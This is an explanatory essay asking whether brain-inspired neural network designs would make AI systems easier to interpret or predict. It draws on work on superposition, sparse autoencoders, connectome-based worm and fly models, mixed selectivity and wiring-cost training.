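# Would brain-like architectures make AI systems easier to interpret or predict?

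## What do "brain-like", "interpretable" and "predictable" mean?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Nearly all current AI systems run on such networks, and the basic idea came from the study of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could perform simple calculations. Engineers kept that idea but left out most of the other biology. Their networks can now write software and pass medical licensing exams, but even the people who build them can explain little about how they produce their answers. Some researchers argue that adding more of the biology would make the networks easier to understand.

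A brain-like architecture is a network whose units, wiring, learning rule or large-scale organisation its designers deliberately copied from nervous systems. A network is interpretable to the extent that people can say what its parts represent and do, and can confirm this with tests. It is predictable to the extent that people can say in advance what it will do on inputs, or over periods, that nobody has tested yet. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that people cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour in current models because they do not understand the models' internal mechanisms. That is plausible, but a system can have one property without the other. The equations of a double pendulum are short and well understood, yet people can forecast its path only for a short while. A dog's owner can predict a good deal about the dog without knowing anything about its neurons.

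### How a network computes and learns

Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of the connection that carried the number. It then adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a ReLU unit receives the numbers 3 and 1 over connections with weights 0.5 and −2, and has a bias of 1. The total is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −1.5 and the output is 0. The output is called the unit's activation, and researchers say that a unit with a high activation "fires", as a nerve cell does.

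Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Large models have billions of weights or more. Training sets these weights, starting from random values, by feeding the network examples. A formula scores how wrong each output is, and this score is the training loss. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), so its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that came next. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. A further step nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats.

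A conventional deep network is a layered network of simple units that learns by backpropagation, with no penalty for long connections and no imposed division into regions. Today it is usually a transformer, the design behind current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in alternating attention and feed-forward steps. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) describes an attention step as computing a query, a key and a value for every token. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first, and values then flow between tokens in proportion to these scores. Many such mechanisms, called attention heads, run in parallel. A feed-forward step, made of ordinary units, then recodes each token separately.

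### Five ways to resemble a brain

"Brain-like" can refer to a network's units. Neurons send brief all-or-nothing pulses called spikes, while the units of a conventional artificial network pass on continuous numbers. Neurons also do some of their computing in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. Zador, Fellous and colleagues write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, and that the millisecond timing of spikes carries information.

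A designer can instead copy the learning rule. Backpropagation needs an error signal that travels from the output back through every layer, and it is not obvious how a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells) could receive one. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, needs no such signal. It strengthens a connection when the cells at its two ends are active together. In the simplest form, the change in a weight equals a small learning rate times the activity of the sending unit times the activity of the receiving unit. With a rate of 0.1 and activities of 1 and 0.5, the weight grows by 0.05. If the receiving unit is inactive, the weight doesn't change. This is a local learning rule because it uses only signals available at the connection. In this simple form, weights between units with positive activities can only grow, so practical versions add some form of decay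 or limit. The rule also doesn't take into account whether the network's answer was right. Brains at least partly address this with chemical signals such as dopamine, which Zador and colleagues describe as specifying whether to learn and how much.

An architecture can also be brain-like in its wiring. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is full of loops, and at least as many connections run back from higher to lower areas as run forward. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy. Designers can imitate this constraint by giving each unit a position in space and adding a training penalty that grows with the length and strength of the connections between units. They can also copy an animal's wiring from its connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. The fruit fly connectome has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

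A system can also be brain-like in its large-scale organisation, meaning its division into structures with different jobs. In the brain, the hippocampus stores single episodes after one or a few exposures, while the neocortex slowly learns patterns across many episodes. A designer can divide an AI system in a similar way even if its units are otherwise ordinary.

The last kind of likeness is a match in activity, which can appear even when nobody has copied the brain. Researchers record people's brains while they listen to a story, give the same story to a network, and test whether a regression on the network's activations predicts the recordings. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* notes that language models such as GPT-2, an OpenAI transformer from 2019, explain a substantial share of the variation in brain responses, even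 though they learn and are built very differently from the brain. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* reports that individual attention heads within a network also predict activity in specific regions of the cortex. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) describe a closer resemblance in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*. They gave a transformer position signals that the network updates step by step, and it developed units that behave like place cells and grid cells, the neurons mammals use to keep track of where they are.

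A network can be brain-like in one of these ways without being brain-like in the others. GPT-2's activity matches the brain's fairly well, even though GPT-2 has no spikes, Hebbian learning, feedback wiring or imposed regions. A designer can wire a network of spiking units in any way and train it with a version of backpropagation. So we can infer little about the other four kinds of likeness from evidence that one kind makes a network readable.

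Some neuroscientists treat the transformer as a candidate model of the brain. König and Negrello map its parts onto the cortical column, a small vertical block of cortex. Each column corresponds to a token, feedback arriving in the top layer supplies the queries, and the stream from layer 4 up to layers 2 and 3 carries the values. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that the cortex runs the transformer's equations. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, makes a looser case that transformers are the best available computational models of language and reasoning, and that whether the brain uses an analogous mechanism is an open question. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* takes the opposite view, noting that transformers lack recurrent connections and internal dynamics, and that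 attention multiplies two patterns of activity, which is awkward to do with neurons.

This dispute complicates experiments even while it remains unsettled. A test that compares a "brain-like" network with a transformer may be comparing two networks that resemble the brain in different ways. If one is easier to interpret, the reason could be either resemblance, or a property like sparsity that has no necessary connection with brains.

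### Why conventional networks are hard to read

The Transmitter points out that every connection, weight and bias of ChatGPT is known, but that this has not brought an immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

Much of the difficulty of interpreting trained networks comes from polysemantic units, which respond to several concepts with no evident relation. Many units are like this. A network of monosemantic units, which each respond to one recognisable concept, would be comparatively easy to label. Neuroscientists see something similar to polysemanticity in real brains and call it mixed selectivity. The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French",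 and the dimensions of a layer are its units.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and two dimensions. Red, green and blue can each be represented by an arrow in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If two neurons hold the horizontal and vertical coordinates, red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the horizontal neuron changes with all three colours and has no single meaning. The colours are still recoverable. Measuring along the red arrow gives 1 for pure red and −0.5 for pure green, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. An error called interference appears only when colours occur together. For example, when red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If most features are absent from most inputs, interference is rare, and the network can represent extra features with little error.

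*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, showed that small networks do learn arrangements of this sort, with features forming triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The paper also cautioned that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features with perpendicular arrows don't interfere with each other, but still give two polysemantic neurons if the arrows are rotated away from the neurons' axes. In that case, a training method could produce single-meaning neurons just by lining the features up with those axes.

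Sparse autoencoders try to separate the features after training. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes the activations of one layer, converts them into a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. Its standard training objective is to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the vector of activations, x̂ the reconstruction, z the long list, and λ a number that sets how heavily the objective penalises nonzero entries. The hope is that each entry of z corresponds to one feature. Early studies found entries for DNA sequences and for legal terminology.

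*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Each design reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what the network represents, which is one reason to want networks that are readable without such tools.

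### Three tests of interpretability

The automated interpretability score measures how well a description of a unit predicts when it fires. In OpenAI's 2023 method, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, GPT-4 reads five excerpts on which a neuron fires most strongly and writes a short description. GPT-4 then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. About 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more. Activity in GPT-2 models also predicts brain recordings, so this kind of likeness to the brain evidently does not make single neurons easy to describe.

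The score has known weaknesses. Testing a description on text where the unit fires does little to show whether the description also wrongly covers text where the unit doesn't fire. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a feature in a sparse autoencoder fires in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts, and proposes tests that include text where it doesn't fire. More worryingly, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Small differences in this score are therefore not good evidence that one architecture is more readable than another.

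Ablation is a stricter test, in which the experimenter switches off part of the network and checks whether the expected ability, and no other, fails. It catches cases the score misses, because a unit can have an excellent description but no effect on the network's output.

The remaining test is the size of the circuit, the small set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. A person is more likely to be able to follow a circuit with fewer parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) combined this test with ablation. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part was fixed at its average activation.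 The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar training loss. One of them, which closes a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, needed 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections. Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance. Apart from the missing weights and a mild limit on activity, these were fairly standard transformers trained by backpropagation, so it is hard to attribute the gain to biology. Gao and colleagues also call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that a person could understand them.

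### Three senses of predictability

In its narrowest sense, "predictable" means stable, so that a small change in the input does not produce a large change in the output. Conventional networks can fail badly at this on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong. Superposition may be part of the cause, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) investigates the connection. A stable system can still make the same mistake on similar inputs, so knowing that a system is stable is not enough to predict where its mistakes will be.

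A predictable system makes errors that people can anticipate. Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that recognises cats facing the camera but may fail when they are upside down. Few people would make that mistake or think to check for it. Zador and colleagues cite medical imaging classifiers that perform worse when used at a different hospital, with other scanners and patients. One way to study this is error consistency, which measures how much more often two systems, such as a network and a person, are both right or both wrong on the same items than their accuracies alone would produce.

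The most demanding sense of "predictable" is extrapolation, which means using what is known about a system on short tasks or at small scale to forecast its behavior on longer tasks or in larger models. Gao and colleagues report a rare case in which reading a circuit gave such a forecast. One of their sparse models had to decide whether a list in Python code needed one closing bracket or two. Its circuit detected opening brackets, averaged that signal over the preceding text, and compared the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read. This result covers only one task in small models, and Gao and colleagues say that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

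## Why expect a brain-like network to be readable, when brains themselves are hard to read?

Neuroscientists have studied brains for over a century and still cannot fully explain how a brain recognises a face or plans a sentence. A designer who wants a readable network therefore needs a specific reason to copy the brain. Researchers offer at least four reasons, which rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

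### Four arguments for copying the brain

According to the wiring argument, a network penalized for long connections, as a brain is, will place units that exchange a lot of information close together, forming modules that people can see on a map of the network. The argument holds only if each module also does one job that a person could name. Short connections alone don't guarantee this, since neighbouring units could share several unrelated jobs.

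Firing also takes a lot of energy. A brain runs on about the power of a low-energy lightbulb, as the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* notes, so it can't have most of its neurons firing hard at once. The activity argument is that a network with few active units gives an observer less to explain, and that each active unit should carry important information. It assumes that this information will be a single recognisable concept, which is doubtful. A unit that fires for only one input in a thousand might still respond to unrelated things, such as violins, tax law and the letter Q.

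The toolkit argument is more practical: if an AI system has the same layout as a brain, neuroscientists could apply their labels to it ("this part does the job of the hippocampus") and use their methods on it, such as recording from single cells and removing parts. This would help only if the labels are right for the brain and stay right for the network after training, and if the methods work.

The resemblance argument is about predictability and doesn't require anyone to read the network. If a system processes information as people do, it should generalise as people do and make the same mistakes, and people have a lifetime of practice at anticipating each other. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a research roadmap, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) hope for "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". For the prediction to hold, the system would have to resemble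 people in whatever determines behaviour in new situations, which is hard to check beforehand.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The toolkit argument is difficult to test on a brain, because nobody knows what the right explanation of a brain looks like. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead used a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor from the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, connect to each other. Jonas and Kording simulated every transistor while the chip started up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour.

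They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm that groups cells by their connections to sort transistors in one region of the chip into several types. Some of these types corresponded to functions, such as storing a bit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping revealed little about how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording next tried lesions, disabling one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 200 that two games needed and 186 that only one game needed. Disabling any of the others made no difference. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the lesion has broken. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the 186 that the chip has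 Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

Recordings were just as misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a visual neuron's firing might, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had any direct role in setting brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, which were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which got some answers right, but for the game Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic) on the registers (which hold other working values). Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals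 are real, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip executes an instruction.

An engineer explains the chip as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these repeatedly fetch and execute instructions. The methods mostly examined single transistors or regional averages, and each game used many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled the exact code the chip ran, and that anyone who already knew processors contain adders could have looked for one.

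This is a problem for the wiring argument as well as the toolkit argument. The chip is deterministic and has modules in distinct places, and the experimenters could record everything, yet the standard methods didn't reveal what the modules do. The analogy is limited, though, because the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's program, outside the processor, whereas a neural network's abilities are in its own weights. A lesion that destroys exactly one ability is therefore better evidence of specialisation in a network than in a chip. Gao and colleagues also avoided one of the chip study's problems in their experiments on weight-sparse transformers by testing small, separate tasks, such as closing a quotation mark.

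### The worm: a known wiring diagram and a poor forecast

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. Its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986, but finishing it took decades. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) described a major gap that had remained in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and cautioned that wiring alone may not be enough to understand what a nervous system does.

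Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts the way signals travel between its neurons. In 113 worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording from the other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, about 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, either directly or through intermediate cells.

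They then compared these responses with a connectome-based simulation that accounted for every path between two neurons. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect prediction, was below zero, which means the simulation did worse than guessing the average response every time.

Part of the problem is that a wiring diagram often doesn't show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs in the simulation to fit their measurements as closely as possible, without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor. Some signals also travel outside the wiring, because neurons release chemicals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the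 right receptors. In mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, the responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. Randi and colleagues identified 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through these chemicals, often as fast as pairs with synapses.

The poor fit is limited evidence, because the worms were immobilised and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible left the strain much less active than ordinary worms. The simulation's timing assumptions could also be wrong. Still, some pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and that finding doesn't depend on the simulation.

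The worm's behaviour remains only partly predictable from its wiring. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, large parts of the nervous system lack electrical measurements, no simulation approach includes neuropeptides, and models' predictions are limited to seconds. *Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) proposes a model that combines electrical, synaptic, neuropeptide and hormonal signalling with signalling by monoamines such as dopamine. In this analysis, each of five networks reduces to a few dominant feedback loops, some of which match circuits biologists already knew.

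Researchers have had more success explaining single behaviours when they record neurons and intervene on them as well as studying the connectome. In a 2026 study that SoylentNews describes, Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and colleagues at MIT followed ten neurons as worms steered towards or away from smells. They identified which cells detected the smell, planned the turn, switched the worm into reverse and carried out the turn. The activity of one neuron, SAA, predicted which way the worm would turn. The sequence also depended on tyramine, a chemical released by another neuron, and removing it largely disrupted the sequence. So people can follow a circuit in a brain, at least for one behaviour in a very small animal, but this circuit would have been hard to recover from the connectome alone.

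The worm's example carries over only partly to AI, because an artificial network normally has no chemicals drifting between its units, and we know the exact strength and sign of every weight. The worm is strong evidence that a map of connections is not enough to understand a network, but much weaker evidence that a small network is unreadable when all its weights are known. Controllers modelled on worm circuits allow a more direct test of whether such a network is readable.

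The worm results also give little reason to think that copying a connectome brings benefits by itself. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output stage. Randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better on the test tasks, although the results varied a lot with the set-up.

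### The fly: wiring plus a task

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network that copies the wiring of the fly's motion-vision pathways (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). The network has 45,669 simulated neurons of 64 types, each corresponding to a real neuron, and about 1.5 million connections.

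Lappalainen and colleagues knew from the connectome how many synapses connect each pair of neurons, but not a neuron's resting voltage, how quickly it responds, or the strength of a single synapse. They assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, which left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. They used separate data on gene expression to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. To find the 734 numbers, they trained the network by backpropagation to detect motion in video clips.

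They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies of flies, none of which they had used in training. For 32 cell types, biologists already knew whether the cell responds more strongly to light increasing or decreasing. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best version was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that cell types T4 and T5 detect motion, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones.

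A control experiment separated the contribution of the wiring from that of the task. With the full connectome but random values for the unknown numbers, the network still predicted the preference for light or dark well, but it did badly at predicting which cells respond to a particular direction of motion. Training on the task without the detailed wiring also gave poor predictions. The wiring alone doesn't specify the properties of the cells and synapses, and Lappalainen and colleagues could fill these in only because decades of biological research had established that the circuit detects motion. Nobody can state the function of most of the human cortex, or of a general-purpose language model, that briefly.

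Even the wiring and the task together didn't determine what every cell did. The versions fell into three groups according to the behavior of T4c, a cell that responds to upward motion in real flies. It responded to upward motion in one group and downward motion in another, and had no preferred direction in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were almost the same, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. A designer who copies the wiring and trains the result therefore can't assume that each part has taken on its biological role.

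The fly model's success is consistent with the worm simulation's failure because the two tests were quite different. The fly model covers one sensory system, in which the same small circuit repeats hundreds of times across the eye, and training supplied the missing values. The worm simulation covered most of the head, where neurons differ much more from one another, and it was not trained on a task.

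Lappalainen and colleagues also tested whether sparse wiring had helped. They built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, varying the proportion of possible connections present. They then trained new networks using only the knowledge of which units were connected in the originals, and compared the activity of matching units. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. So the benefit came from sparse connections, which any network can have. But when they also supplied rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. People who study an AI model already have the exact strengths, so this advantage matters for biologists but largely disappears for AI. Sparsity may still help a person follow a circuit.

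Two further studies of the fly offer some support for the wiring argument. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used only the wiring diagram to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and that they signal the orientation of edges. Experimenters still need to test this. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) reports that small, independent groups of neurons best describe the activity of a fly brain modelled from its connectome, and that stimulating one group has little effect outside it. Such groups would count as modules in a useful sense. However, other analyses of connectome data have found short paths between almost any two neurons, and only interventions in real flies can show how independent the groups are.

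### When realistic behaviour misleads

A trained model can also behave like an animal for reasons unrelated to the animal's biology. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm connectome to a simulated fly body. They trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues call the result biologically meaningless and warn that such models are easy to overinterpret.

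Biological wiring may still help with control. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller wired like the fly's brain, which learned to imitate fly movements faster and more accurately than the comparison models. But such a controller could walk well even if its parts don't do what their biological counterparts do. Anyone relying on the toolkit argument therefore has to test each borrowed label again in the trained network. This is also a problem for the resemblance argument. If a system with the wrong nervous system can reproduce the fly movements it was trained on, then acting like a person on familiar tasks is weak evidence that a system will act like a person on unfamiliar ones.

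### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with many

Recordings from patients with epilepsy offer some support for the activity argument. Researchers have found neurons in and around the hippocampus that respond to one particular person across different photographs, and sometimes to the person's written name. Neuroscientists call these concept cells, and they are close to the single-meaning units that interpretability researchers would like to have.

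The prefrontal cortex, by contrast, has many neurons with mixed selectivity. This region is important for planning and for switching between tasks, and one of its mixed neurons might respond to a certain picture only when it comes second in a sequence. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* notes that a given firing rate in such a cell can't be assigned unambiguously to the state of one variable. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that the same area of the primate prefrontal cortex contains both mixed cells and cells that respond only to a number or only to a decision. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* places both kinds on a continuous spectrum, within which highly selective neurons arise.

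A small example shows why mixing is useful. Suppose one neuron signals whether a picture is red (a = 1 if it is, 0 if not) and another signals whether it is square (b = 1 or 0). A third neuron should fire if the picture is red or square, but not both. It computes the weighted sum w₁a + w₂b and fires if the sum is above a threshold θ.

- To stay silent when the picture is neither red nor square, it needs θ ≥ 0.
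- To fire for red alone and for square alone, it needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ.
- Then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so it also fires for red squares, which is wrong.

No choice of weights works. Adding a mixed neuron with activity ab, which fires only for red squares, solves the problem. The third neuron can then compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 when neither or both are, so a threshold of 0.5 always gives the right answer. The mixing has to be non-linear, as multiplication is, because the third neuron can already compute a linear sum such as a + b.

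The mixed neuron raises the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe it. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of ways a simple readout can divide the conditions grows exponentially with dimensionality. It also describes the best-known evidence, a 2013 analysis by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues of recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. They showed that dimensionality is higher when neurons respond to non-linear mixtures of conditions than when they respond to one condition or to simple sums. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information* notes a further benefit, that a population can carry several variables with little interference when other cells read out any one of them.

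If a simple weighted sum can recover a variable from a group of neurons, a researcher can recover it too, even though no single cell has a clear label. This mixing of variables resembles superposition, but non-linear mixing creates new combinations for later cells to use, and it can happen even when there are enough neurons to represent each variable separately.

The main problem with the activity argument is that neurons in the prefrontal cortex mix variables, even though that region evolved under the same energy limits as the rest of the brain. The energy needed for firing evidently doesn't force each neuron to have a single meaning when mixing is useful. A brain-like learning rule may not help either. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random connections only partly account for the mixing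 in monkey prefrontal neurons, and that rewiring inspired by Hebbian learning reproduced the observed pattern. Artificial networks can also mix variables. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that about 22% of units in a trained recurrent network (one with internal loops) responded to both the current task rule and the stimuli. If mixed units are useful for flexible tasks in both brains and machines, the parts of a brain-like AI that do the most general reasoning may be the hardest to label one unit at a time.

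### A simple recipe and a complicated result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a more general reason for doubt. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand its architecture, learning rule and training objective, but nobody can say in a useful way how its millions of trained weights turn a photograph into the answer "cat". Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists would do better to study how the brain learns than to catalogue what its cells represent.

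Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on whether a skill can be compressed into a few rules. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, although there are 255,168 possible games, but no one has found a short set of rules for playing Go at the highest level. They think recognising objects and using language are more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song features red ones. A system that knows such things has to store them somewhere. If we can only understand short descriptions, then no description of the whole system that we can understand will perform as well as the system does.

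If this is right, it applies to a brain-like network as much as to a transformer, since both have to store the same facts. Replacing backpropagation with a local learning rule changes the training procedure, which was already the part people understood. However, Lillicrap and Kording allow that brains may have properties, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. If so, they ask researchers to specify which properties matter. A designer could then build those in without copying anything else from the brain.

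The argument is weaker against people who want to understand one behaviour at a time. Gao and colleagues found that the circuit for a single task can be small, even though a complete account of a language model may have to be enormous. The argument also doesn't rule out prediction. Lillicrap and Kording point out that knowing the recipe for training a network helps people make useful predictions and interventions, so people could still predict some things about an unreadable network from its training.

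### What full access changes

The obvious reply to this pessimism is that AI researchers have a much easier job than neuroscientists. Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms and a specially bred strain to measure two-thirds of the pairs of neurons in a worm's head. A researcher with a copy of an artificial network can record every unit on any input, change any weight, undo the change and repeat the experiment exactly. Lillicrap and Kording agree that understanding an image-recognition network is without doubt easier than understanding a human brain. This access also weakens much of the evidence from the worm, where hidden chemical signals and unknown synapse strengths caused a lot of the difficulty.

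However, access is not enough. Jonas and Kording had complete access to their microprocessor and still couldn't recover its organisation with standard methods. Similarly, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate language models' training and internal operations, but that the field has many intriguing results and little agreement on an overall framework.

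The reply also gives no reason to favour brain-like networks over conventional ones, because researchers have the same access to both. That access is useful here mainly because it allows controlled comparisons. An experimenter can train the same network with and without a single brain-like feature, such as a wiring cost, and check whether people find the version with the feature easier to read. If a simpler change, such as removing connections at random, works just as well, the improvement didn't depend on the likeness to the brain.

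## Does making long connections costly leave circuits that people can see?

An engineer can swap two units in the same layer of an ordinary network, along with all their connections, without changing the network's outputs. The training loss doesn't depend on the order of the units either, so training doesn't favour an order that a person would find tidy. In a brain, position matters because longer nerve fibres take more material and energy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this is why brains are so modular and artificial networks are not. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), adds a penalty for long connections to the training of an artificial network. This penalty is the only feature copied from the brain, since the units are ordinary and the network still learns by backpropagation.

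### How the training works

BIMT first gives every unit a position on a plane. The units of one layer stand in a row, evenly spaced, and a fixed gap separates each row from the next. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two units plus the gap between their rows. Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ × (sum of d × |w| over all connections)

where w is the weight of a connection and λ sets how heavily wiring counts. (A similar, smaller term covers the biases.)

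Suppose the gap between rows is 0.1 and a connection has a weight of 0.8. If its units are 0.1 apart horizontally, its length is 0.2 and it adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the sum. If they are 1.5 apart, its length is 1.6 and it adds 1.28, eight times as much. The penalty also pushes the longer connection's weight towards zero eight times as hard, so the connection remains only if the prediction loss depends strongly on it.

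Backpropagation changes weights a little at a time, so it can get stuck with two cooperating units at opposite ends of their rows. To move one unit's function to a closer unit, it would first have to weaken a connection that the network relies on. BIMT also swaps units to get around this. Every 200 training steps, it ranks the units in each layer by the total strength of their connections. It then swaps each of the strongest few with whichever unit in the same layer would shorten the wiring most, if any swap would shorten it. The connections move with the units, so the network's outputs stay the same.

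If the rows have no width, every connection has the same length, and the penalty becomes L1 regularisation, a standard way of driving weights to zero. BIMT therefore combines L1 regularisation, an extra penalty for distance, and swapping. Experimenters can remove the last two separately.

### What the diagrams showed

Liu and colleagues trained one network to compute two formulas, y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. The formulas share no inputs, and the network split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. The diagrams draw weak connections as very thin lines, so parts that look separate may still be weakly connected. They trained another network to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One of its layers ended up with three active units, one for each square. A third network learned √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and a single unit in one layer closely tracked the quantity under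 the root.

When trained to separate two crescents of points, the network kept only six hidden units. Liu and colleagues could write the whole network as a formula and show what each connection contributed by removing it. This is about as readable as a network can be, but the classification task is trivial.

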